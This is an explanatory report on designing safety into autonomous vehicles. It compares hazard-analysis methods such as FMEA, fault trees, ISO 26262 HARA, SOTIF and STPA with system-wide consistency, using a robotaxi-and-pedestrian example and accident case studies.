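# Designing safety into autonomous systems: system-wide consistency compared with hazard analysis and interface patching

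## What are the two ways of making an autonomous system safe?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it, with no person directing each step. Robotaxis, cargo drones and planetary landers are examples. Nearly all of them consist of parts that different teams build, and engineers have two broad ways of making sure the assembled machine does not hurt people. In hazard analysis and interface patching, they search for ways the machine could do harm, add a safeguard against each, and repair faults where parts meet. In system-wide consistency, they give all the parts the same assumptions, the same learned encoding of the world or the same picture of the situation from the start, so that fewer faults arise where they meet.

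### One pedestrian, four modules

A robotaxi is travelling at 17 mph along a residential street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) register the change within a fraction of a second. In the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, the sensor data pass through four modules, each with its own task. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. Its output might be "person, 12 metres ahead, moving left at 2 metres per second". Prediction forecasts the pedestrian's path over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to choose a trajectory, here a hard stop in lane. Control converts the trajectory into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering.

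*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning, behaviour planning and motion planning, all of which use the map, the car's location and the forecast. Path planning finds the way to the destination. Behaviour planning then chooses the manoeuvre. Because nobody can know whether the pedestrian will run on or jump back, it often uses probabilistic models such as Markov decision processes, which compare actions by the range of outcomes each could lead to. Motion planning then produces a trajectory that the car can physically follow, within safety and comfort limits that *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists among the inputs to motion planning.

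An interface is the point where one module passes data or commands to another, together with the meaning, units and timing that both sides assume. Any of these can go wrong even when both modules work perfectly. If perception reports the pedestrian's speed in metres per second and prediction reads the number as kilometres per hour, the forecast will give her 3.6 times as long as she needs to reach the car's lane. If perception measures her distance from the front bumper and planning measures it from the rear axle, the two distances will differ by three or four metres in an ordinary car. At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres a second, so if her position reaches the planner 200 milliseconds late, the car will be a metre and a half closer to her than the planner calculates.

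Engineers accept this exposure because they can debug separate modules one at a time and replace one without changing the rest. *AROLA* (2026), an architecture for small-scale autonomous racing cars, has eight layers, each an interchangeable module, connected through the standard interfaces of ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. When such a car misbehaves, an engineer can look for the layer at fault by inspecting what crossed each interface, but this assumes that one of the layers is at fault.

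A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 suggests there may not always be one. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school and crossed quickly between it and a stopped SUV. An unoccupied Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked and struck her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, though a 15 mph school zone ended only about 40 feet away. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures are Waymo's, the second from its own model, and the investigators have not yet given an impact speed.

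If Waymo's account is right, perception, planning and brakes all worked, and the car still hit a child. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 minus 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so by rough arithmetic a car that began the same braking at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The result therefore depended on the speed the car had chosen before anyone was visible, as well as on how fast it reacted. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026), which is not the task of any one module.

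### Hazards and operating conditions

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss, such as an injury, under some worst-case conditions in the environment. In the van example, the hazard is that the robotaxi is going too fast to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. That state exists every time the robotaxi passes a van at that speed, even though on most days nobody steps out. The definition excludes the pedestrian and a worn brake pad, though everyday speech would call both hazards. The pedestrian is part of the environment, which the designer does not control, and the worn brake pad is a possible cause of a hazard.

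ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. Under that definition, a car that passes the van too fast presents no hazard if it is driving as its designers intended. So two competent engineers could list the hazards of the same robotaxi and disagree about whether its speed past parked vans belongs on the list.

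The answer also depends on where and when the car drives. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. The NTSB explains that a Level 4 car does all of the driving itself, but only within particular areas or conditions. The designers decide whether those conditions include a school street at 8:30 in the morning, and they can exclude it as a safeguard.

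### The same fault, handled twice

Hazard analysis starts from a list of hazards and works back to their causes. This report mostly discusses two methods, HARA, which ISO 26262 prescribes and which rates each hazard, and STPA, which looks for unsafe commands anywhere in the system. For the van, the analysis might yield a speed cap beside parked vehicles and an emergency brake that works independently of the planner. Testing then reveals a fault. Perception loses the pedestrian for an instant as she passes the van's mirror, prediction treats her as a new object with no known speed, and the planner briefly releases the brakes. The engineers add a filter that keeps any person on record for half a second after the last detection. This is an interface patch, a local rule between modules that stops a known fault. It is quick to write and leaves both modules unchanged.

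An engineer who favours system-wide consistency would see this as a symptom of perception and prediction having different rules for when a person is no longer present. If both used one rule, or shared a single track of each person, the filter would be unnecessary. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar weakness in modular driving systems generally, which it faults for "brittle interfaces": developers often tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector can score very well on thousands of pedestrians in plain view and still do badly on a half-hidden one whose presence determines whether the car should brake.

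A second complaint against hazard lists is that they record old discoveries. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, compares accumulated best practice to a log of the spots in a haystack where people once found needles. The log is little help when new technology changes the shape of the haystack. The comparison fits the methods DNV has in mind, which look only for failed components, but it fits hazard analysis as a whole less well, since some methods also search for bad interactions between parts that work.

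### Three meanings of consistency

People who argue for consistency do not always mean the same thing by it, and evidence for one meaning says little about the others.

Sometimes they mean that teams share assumptions during development. For example, the perception and planning teams write down the same units, the same reference point on the car, the same maximum delay and the same operational design domain (ODD). Standard interfaces such as *AROLA*'s help, but a message format can specify that a "position" field holds three numbers without specifying which point on the pedestrian they describe.

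A shared learned representation, by contrast, forms during training. A neural network turns its input into an internal numerical encoding, its representation, and engineers can train several modules around a common one. End-to-end training also uses errors in the final driving decision to correct the earlier stages, so that perception learns to encode what planning needs. Waymo, for example, builds its driving software, simulator and evaluation tool on a common model, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). No written specification defines what the modules share, which is a drawback. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* credits joint optimisation with simpler architectures and better efficiency, but lists interpretability and safety guarantees among its difficulties.

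The remaining sense concerns the car's moment-to-moment operation on the road. Camera data show a head above the van's bonnet, but lidar detects nothing there. The system needs a single answer about whether a person is present, and every module must act on it at the same moment. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats this as a core ability of any autonomous agent, which must consistently update one model of its environment by matching what it perceives to patterns it already holds. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that the agent should draw inferences from its knowledge, for example that a driver who is signalling will probably turn, while keeping all its knowledge free of contradiction. According to the same paper, this requires a formal representation of knowledge, which current machine learning does not support.

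A system can have one of these without the others. Two teams whose shared documents contain no errors can still ship a car whose camera and lidar disagree. A network trained end to end can have a common representation throughout and still be trained on data from a city where school zones work differently.

### Safety as an emergent property

Much of the argument for consistency rests on a claim from systems theory that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and belongs to the whole. Nancy Leveson of MIT is the engineer most closely associated with this claim. A car's weight, by contrast, can be found by weighing its parts separately and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions that make this kind of part-by-part analysis work: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the assembly, there are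 no feedback loops among them, and their interactions can be examined in pairs. The electromechanical machines of the past met these conditions well enough, but systems full of software often don't.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence slightly differently, calling a property emergent if it has a short description at the level of the whole system but only an unwieldy one at the level of the parts. "The car can stop within the road it knows to be clear" is a short description of the whole. Describing the same property module by module means specifying sensor ranges, detection delays, sightlines, tyre grip and speed choices, and the acceptable value of each depends on all the others. Safety also depends on context. Leveson's *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun that fires every time, which is safe to shoot in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall,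 though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

Accidents support at least part of the claim, that parts which meet their requirements can together cause a disaster. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs signalled the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the false signals as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such events system failures, as opposed to component failures, and count many of the worst recent accidents among them, including the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

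Even if danger lies in the interactions between parts, making the parts agree does not necessarily make the system safe. In the lander's development there was a gap, since a known fact about the legs never reached the software requirements. In flight, though, the sensor signal and the software's record of the situation matched exactly, so there was no disagreement to find, but both were wrong. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes every controller as acting on a process model, a set of beliefs about the current state of the thing it controls. Two controllers can share a false belief. If perception classes the half-hidden pedestrian as part of the van, then prediction, planning and control can all work from the same consistent picture of an empty road.

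Leveson's own standard example, air traffic control, supports the same conclusion. The separation of aircraft is an emergent property of the airspace. Controllers achieve it by enforcing a constraint, a minimum distance, on airlines that have their own schedules and interests, so the airlines do not need to think alike. Folding everything into one large learned model and calling it a single part does not help either. Kroll and colleagues point out that this merely packs a vast array of components and inputs, along with human discretion, into one box. Emergence does support looking at interactions as well as parts, which both approaches can do or neglect.

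### A difference of emphasis

STPA, a method Leveson drew from her theory, is both a hazard analysis and a system-wide method. Analysts use it to find hazards and their causes, but they model the whole control structure, including people, before examining any part of it.

Almost no one uses either approach alone. Waymo (2026) presents its shared model and the safety governance that evaluates the result as two halves of the work. DNV criticizes component-by-component methods but concedes in a footnote that reliable parts and redundancy can be important to safety, though not sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the avoidance of faults, their correction while the system runs, and recovery after failure, with the balance depending on the technology and the consequences of failure. They also describe a different spectrum, between trusting learned components themselves and relying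 on simpler guards around them.

The two approaches differ in where engineers put their effort when a fault appears. For the pedestrian who vanished behind the van's mirror, one team adds its half-second filter and moves on to the next item, while another revises the tracking rule in both modules and then has to retest both.

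## How does hazard analysis work?

Hazard analysis is a search for ways a system could do harm, and its methods differ mainly in where the search starts. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, distinguishes forward from backward searches, which follow events in time, and bottom-up from top-down searches, which move between the parts of a system and the whole. For the robotaxi and the pedestrian behind the van, an engineer could start from a failed lidar unit and ask what happens next, or start from the collision and ask what could have led to it. Causes that are easy to see from one starting point can be easy to miss from another, so engineers often use several methods on the same vehicle.

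### Starting from a broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, ask how each one can fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the vehicle. One row of the robotaxi's FMEA might list a failure mode in which the front lidar returns nothing from the right-hand side of its view, perhaps because of dirt on the cover or a dead laser. The car then has only cameras and radar covering the gap in front of the van, and it may detect a half-hidden pedestrian late or not at all. The engineers add a safeguard, such as a self-test that makes the car slow down and leave the road when part of the view goes blank. Leveson and Thomas explain that a variant called FMECA considers only failures that can lead to a critical loss.

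Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines individual parts thoroughly, and a supplier can apply it to a lidar without seeing the rest of the car. But it considers failures one at a time and misses hazards that arise without anything breaking.

### Starting from the collision

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The engineer starts with the unwanted event at the top, here "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path", and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate means any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

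Suppose the car fails to brake if perception misses the pedestrian OR the brakes do not respond. Perception misses her only if the camera AND the lidar both miss her. The brakes do not respond only if the main circuit AND the backup both fail. With invented figures for one encounter, let the camera miss her 1 time in 1,000 and the lidar 1 time in 500, and let the main brake circuit fail 1 time in 100,000 and the backup 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probabilities under an AND gate multiply:

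- perception misses her: 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002
- the brakes do not respond: 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001

For two independent events, the probability under an OR gate is exactly 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is almost the same as p + q when the numbers are this small. The total is 0.00000201, or about one encounter in 500,000. The brakes contribute half a percent of that, so better brakes would hardly change the result.

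The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If the lidar also misses the pedestrian in half the cases where the camera does, because the van hides the pedestrian from both, the perception branch's probability becomes 0.001 × 0.5, or one encounter in 2,000. That is 250 times the earlier figure.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for extracting smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. A fault tree that multiplied the probabilities of battery venting and smoke extraction failure as if they were independent would have underestimated the chance of both happening together.

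Their more basic objection is that multiplying probabilities assumes failures are random, which they argue is not true of software and people. A worn bearing fails at some average rate, but a detection network given the same image will normally make the same mistake, so its "1 in 1,000" error rate depends as much on the mix of streets in the test as on the network. Still, engineers need some kind of rate to judge whether a detector is good enough.

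### Rating a hazard with HARA

For cars, engineers determine how reliable the brakes have to be through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), not through either of these methods. They carry out HARA in the concept phase of ISO 26262, before detailed design.

Analysts first need a list of hazards, and ISO 26262 does not prescribe a way of finding them. In a study of nine automated driving systems for buses, the US Federal Transit Administration used two methods, STPA and an older one called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). In HAZOP, analysts take each function and apply guidewords such as "less than intended", "intermittent" and "when not requested". For example, if the function "detects vehicles ahead of the bus" is intermittent, the bus may accelerate when it should not. The analysts derived 235 malfunctions from 55 functions. After comparing the results of both methods, they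 had 18 vehicle-level hazards, most of which also apply to cars. The two specific to buses were moving while a passenger door is open and stopping too far from the kerb for people to get off safely.

The engineers then pair each hazard with a situation, because weak braking on an empty road is a different matter from weak braking beside a school. ISO 26262 calls the pair a hazardous event. They rate it on three scales:

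- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means that the situation takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99 drivers in 100 could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer than 90 could.

A matrix in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A is QM, for quality management, meaning the company's normal quality procedures are enough. If no rating is zero, the sum of the three ratings determines the result: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

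| Hazardous event (illustrative ratings) | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking too weak on a street with pedestrians; an attentive driver can press the pedal | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The same, with nobody on board who can brake | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same, but only at the moment when someone steps out from behind a van | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |

The last row shows how much the level depends on the wording of the situation. The car and the street are the same, but a narrower description is true less often, so exposure drops from E4 to E1 and the level from D to A. The Federal Transit Administration notes that ISO 26262 requires situations to be broad enough to avoid lowering the level inappropriately. What counts as broad enough is a matter of judgement, and so are the ratings, which Monkhouse (2022) calls subjective measures in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control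 Hazard Causes*.

Monkhouse also points out that the standard uses the ASIL in two senses. In the concept phase, it measures the risk of a hazardous event. Later, it sets how rigorously engineers must design and test whatever prevents that event. The safety goal links the two senses. It is a top-level requirement, such as "the car must not brake less than commanded", and it takes its ASIL from the hazardous event it addresses.

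Engineers can also split a demanding safety goal between independent parts. *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)* (Lindland, 2023) describes meeting ASIL D with two separate paths from sensors to brakes, each built to ASIL B, provided that they share no common cause of failure. The two paths form the same kind of AND gate described earlier.

### Controllability without a driver

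The controllability scale comes from a time when every car had a driver. Monkhouse traces its automotive use to European research projects of the early 1990s and says the scale is based on the assumptions that the driver is always in control and aware of the surroundings, and that the car can switch off a failed electronic function and leave the driver to cope.

Hazard analysis works well for older systems and can produce numerical safety limits. In Monkhouse's example, an engine controller must not let the car exceed the acceleration the driver requested by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. Engineers expect the driver to notice and compensate for any excess within that limit.

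Partial automation weakens the assumption that drivers are attentive. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, turns the driver into a supervisor who has to take over if that car brakes sharply. Monkhouse draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's argument, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. A C1 rating based on attentive drivers may therefore overstate how easily people can take control after watching a machine drive for an hour.

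A robotaxi has no driver to rate. An engineer can cautiously put C3 in every row, but then the level depends on severity and exposure alone. Lindland goes further and claims that steering, acceleration and braking in cars at Levels 3 to 5 always receive ASIL D. This is probably close to right for a car in ordinary traffic, because the same brakes serve the car at every speed and have to meet the highest level among their hazards. But the matrix does not imply ASIL D for every hazardous event, since a fault that could cause only light injuries cannot reach D whatever its other ratings.

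Alternatively, the engineer could count on other people to prevent the collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that another driver may do so, for example by accelerating out of the way. A pedestrian may jump back. But it would be hard to defend relying on a nine-year-old who has just run out between two cars to do that.

Removing the driver also changes what counts as a safe response to a failure. A faulty cruise control can be switched off because a person is there to drive. A robotaxi has no driver to take over if its planner is switched off, so enough of the car must keep working for it to stop somewhere safe. This is another reason for the two independent paths.

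### Working as designed, but not well enough

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. According to Monkhouse, practitioners disagreed about whether a detector that is not good enough counts as malfunctioning. The exclusion left a serious gap for systems that depend on sensing their surroundings. In 2019 ISO published a first specification to fill it, and in 2022 it published the full standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

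The standard's central term is functional insufficiency, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain its two forms. The specification may be inadequate, such as when engineers choose a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, or the performance may be inadequate, such as when the detector misses too many people. An insufficiency causes harm only under a triggering condition, a combination of circumstances that exposes it. For the van, that might be low sun, a pedestrian in a grey coat and a mirror at the height of her head.

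The process resembles HARA at first. Engineers describe the system and its operational design domain, identify and rate hazards, and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how often these will lead to a hazard. Next, they test known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they change the design and reassess it. Monitoring continues after the cars are on the road.

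Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that the standard has no way to describe errors that matter only when they persist. If a detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the vehicle may briefly fail to brake, but it can make up for this by braking harder afterwards. If the misses continue for long enough, harder braking can no longer make up for them.

A rough calculation gives the limit for the robotaxi. The car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, the car can travel about 8 metres, or for roughly one second, before it must start braking. Delays in computing and in the brakes use up part of that second. At ten frames a second, missing one frame hardly matters, but missing ten in a row takes up the whole second and probably means a collision.

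In the method that Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose, engineers work backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour to the error patterns in each module that could produce it. They put those patterns into a fault tree in place of broken parts and derive a requirement on perception, such as an upper limit on how often it may lose a pedestrian for most of a second. This partly answers the objection that software does not fail at random, because the rate now refers to how often the triggering conditions occur on real roads. Engineers still have to estimate that rate from data that represent those roads.

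ISO 21448 leaves some of ISO 26262's problems unsolved. It uses the same rating scheme, including controllability. Monkhouse adds that including the environment in the analysis greatly increases the number of combinations to consider, which makes it harder to decide when to stop looking. Engineers can argue that they have dealt with every internal fault that could cause a hazard, but they cannot list every combination of light, clothing and parked vehicles.

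### Starting from commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that hazards arise from inadequate control. Leveson contrasts this with the usual explanation in safety engineering, a chain of failures leading back to a root cause. Analysts using STPA therefore look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. The method has four steps.

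**To define the purpose** of the analysis, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a person, and which states of the whole vehicle, called hazards, could lead to them. They then reverse each hazard to get a constraint. In the van example, the constraint is that the car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving components out of it. An analyst who lists "brake failure" as a hazard has already decided to look for the cause in the brakes.

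Analysts **model the control structure**, a diagram of who or what commands what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In a robotaxi service, the operating company decides where and when the cars drive. The driving software commands the brakes and steering, and sensors send feedback about the car and the road. Each controller has a control algorithm, the rule it uses to choose commands based on its process model.

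**Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Brake | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake when a pedestrian is entering the lane ahead | The software does not pull over when a sensor fault has left the car unable to see to one side |
| Given | The software brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | The software pulls over while a person is trapped under the car |
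| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes only after the stopping distance has become longer than the gap | The software starts to pull over before checking that the cycle lane is clear |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the lane | The software ends the manoeuvre with the rear of the car still in traffic |

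Every entry specifies a situation because braking and pulling over are dangerous only in certain situations. The column for pulling over is more instructive because engineers tend to think of it as the safe response when something has gone wrong.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the proof covers only the types of command error. Analysts still have to think of the situations themselves. In its bus study, the Federal Transit Administration tried to make this part systematic too. Its analysts listed the conditions relevant to each command and went through the combinations, using six guidewords instead of the original four. They warned that too many conditions make the set of combinations unmanageable.

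The analysts then identify loss scenarios by asking why a controller would give each unsafe command and why a correct command might not take effect. The controller's algorithm may be wrong, or its process model may not match reality because feedback is missing, late, false or misread. A correct brake command may have little effect on a wet road. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes the method can reveal.

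For the nine bus systems, 59 commands led to 476 unsafe control actions and 694 causal scenarios. STPA is a worst-case method and attaches no probability to any of them. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard against it already exists. This prevents a team from dismissing a problem, but it doesn't show which of several hundred problems to work on first. Analysts can trace each item back to a loss and rank the items to some extent by seriousness.

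Government studies have addressed this by using STPA within the ISO 26262 process. NHTSA applied HAZOP, a functional FMEA and STPA to automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The study set 5 safety goals for the vehicle. STPA supplied 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

### A cause with no broken part

One entry in the table is releasing the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the lane. An analyst first identifies what information would lead the planner to do this, which is that she is no longer moving into the car's path. The analyst then asks where that information could come from. For example, perception might drop an object after two frames without a detection, a sensible rule that prevents braking for phantoms, and prediction might treat every new object as stationary until it has been detected twice. If the van's mirror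 hides the pedestrian for two frames, perception drops her, then reports her as a new object when it detects her again. Prediction reports that this object is stationary, and the planner eases off the brakes.

An FMEA of the parts has no row for this cause, because the camera, the computer and the brakes are working and both modules are following their specifications. An FMEA of the functions might well include "track lost for two frames". But to see why that matters, the team would have to know what the prediction module does with a new track, and that information belongs in a different row.

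The STPA scenario leads to a requirement that the car not treat a lost detection as evidence that a person has left or stopped. Either the half-second filter or a single tracking rule for both modules would meet this requirement. Hazard analysis can therefore equally well lead engineers to patch the interface or to make the modules consistent.

An accident in Warsaw in September 1993 followed the same pattern. As Thomas (2018) describes it, the software of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 checked for 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more before allowing the aircraft's stopping systems to work. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, one side first, on a wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water. The wheel brakes were unavailable for 4 seconds and the thrust reversers for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two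 people died. The software had operated as its designers intended, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

Leveson and Thomas's main example of STPA is an automatic aircraft brake. They list wheels skimming on a wet runway and conflicting signals from a crosswind landing among the reasons a touchdown signal might not arrive. Both conditions were present in the Warsaw crash, but the handbook appeared 25 years after it. The example shows that an STPA analysis can include such causes, but not whether a team in the 1980s would have thought to include them. Only comparisons on systems whose faults the analysts do not already know can answer that.

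### When a search becomes a checklist

HARA and STPA have fixed columns, but the team has to work out what goes in them. This makes them different from a checklist, where the user confirms items that someone has already thought of, though people who prefer to design for consistency sometimes dismiss hazard analysis as one. For example, STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action prompt the team to ask when pulling over could be dangerous, but the team has to think of the case where a person is under the car.

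In guidance for Japanese engineers, 向山 (2025) explains that filling in the table of unsafe control actions gives the analysis a degree of objectivity and coverage because the work is fairly mechanical. Analysts who skip the table and look only at the control diagram for ways a hazard might arise risk considering too few angles and leaving large gaps. The guidance lets analysts drop a combination that clearly cannot happen, provided they record why.

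Some parts of the standards are closer to a checklist than others. For example, Monkhouse reports that ISO 21448 suggests prior knowledge, field data and lessons learned as sources of triggering conditions. A team that uses only these sources will find only conditions that someone has already encountered. DNV makes the same criticism of logs of past problems.

More rules can improve the search. Thomas (2025) reports that a more formal version of STPA's last step improved rigour and repeatability and often caught previously unknown flaws, though it took longer to teach. Thomas is assessing his own method, but the claim is plausible because Leveson and Thomas see the most common mistake in that step. Analysts list "sensor failure", "delayed feedback" and "loss of power" as separate items and never connect them into a scenario, so the completed form amounts to something like an FMEA. The equivalent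 shortcut in HARA is to copy the ratings from the previous vehicle model. If that model had a driver, a C1 for weak braking can be carried over to a car without one, and the level comes out as B when it should be D.

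## How much does hazard analysis miss?

Nobody can say what share of a system's hazards an analysis misses, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Researchers instead run several methods on the same system and look for hazards that only one of them finds. This gives a minimum for how many hazards the other methods missed, since it leaves out any that no method found.

### Two analyses of one braking system

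Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They took its description from patents and published papers. One of the researchers analysed the system with STPA, the search for unsafe commands. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then applied FMEA, the search for failures part by part, using the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they took about the same time.

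STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. In the paper's diagram, both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8. The paper's item-by-item table differs slightly because two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. If each of those two hazards is counted once, both methods found 11, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8. The paper's percentages for the different types of hazard fit this second set of counts.

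STPA and FMEA together found 30 distinct hazards, of which STPA missed 8 (27%) and FMEA missed 11 (37%). Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods deliver similar results, which is true of the totals, but a team that used only one method would have missed hazards that the other found.

Some of the missed hazards were serious. The FMEA analyst scored each entry from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores to get a risk number. Three entries shared the top risk number of 80, and STPA missed two of them, the failures to switch from automatic to manual braking and back. FMEA missed three ways the car could start braking for no reason. Neither list contains a human error, although the driver can override the automatic brakes. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves so little human input.

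The study had only one analyst per method, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field. With that experience, the FMEA analyst might have found the missing brake switchover using either method. The STPA analyst also did the first matching of the two lists, and the FMEA analyst changed one item on review.

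The total of 30 also depends on what counts as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would class most of these entries as causes or unsafe commands.

### Estimating what both missed

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both miss. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

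With matches counted once, FMEA found 19 hazards and STPA found 22, including 11 of FMEA's 19 (58%). If STPA found 58% of all hazards, there are about 38 in total (22 ÷ 0.58). The two methods found 30 between them, so about 8 are missing from both lists.

This assumes that the two searches were independent, which they probably weren't. Both analysts read the same documents, so both were likely to find the hazards that are obvious from them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A hazard that nothing in the documents suggests is likely to be missing from both lists. With numbers this small, chance could also move the estimate by several hazards in either direction.

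Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, where STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees and more. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements missing from both official analysis documents. However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines the consequences of each function failing.

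Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered four methods for automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is used to find ordinary variations in several functions that together cause trouble. Sun and Li judged the methods with a framework from research on why people adopt new technology. This framework can help a company choose a method its engineers will be willing to use, but it does not measure how many hazards each method misses. They also discuss combining the methods. The collision avoidance study gives a reason to do this, since its two lists together had 30 hazards and neither had more than 22.

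### More combinations than anyone can check

Using more methods and more analysts lengthens the list but cannot complete it. Suppose 30 conditions could matter when the robotaxi passes the parked van, such as low sun, a wet road, dirt on the lidar cover or a pedestrian in a grey coat. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion. A simulator that checked one combination every second would need 34 years, and a thirty-first condition would double that. In general, *n* parts with *k* possible states each have *kⁿ* combined states, a problem that computer scientists call state explosion.

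Timing adds more cases. A system that either detects or misses the pedestrian in each of ten camera frames can produce 1,024 different sequences. Two such sensors together can produce more than a million.

Engineers can reduce the work by testing conditions in pairs. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 1,740 cases. One test run can cover many of them. Testing every pair exposes any fault that needs only two conditions, but it can miss one that needs low sun, a grey coat and a van mirror at head height together. Testing every group of three raises the number of cases to 32,480 and could still miss a fault that needs four conditions.

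Grouping similar situations saves more effort. If the van's colour makes no difference, analysts don't have to consider white and black vans separately. STPA has an advantage here because it starts with the whole vehicle, where a single hazard such as "too fast to stop within the road known to be clear" covers very many combinations. But analysts have to decide which differences to ignore, and they may wrongly ignore one that matters. For example, the van's colour might matter because black paint can reflect lidar pulses weakly.

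### Events that nobody listed

Even with unlimited time, a computer could check only the conditions it was given. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) argue in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review of research on updating driving software quickly and safely, that driving software based on machine learning needs continuous monitoring on the road. This is partly because of the "unbounded complexity of the environment" and partly because the conditions a car meets drift away from those in its training data.

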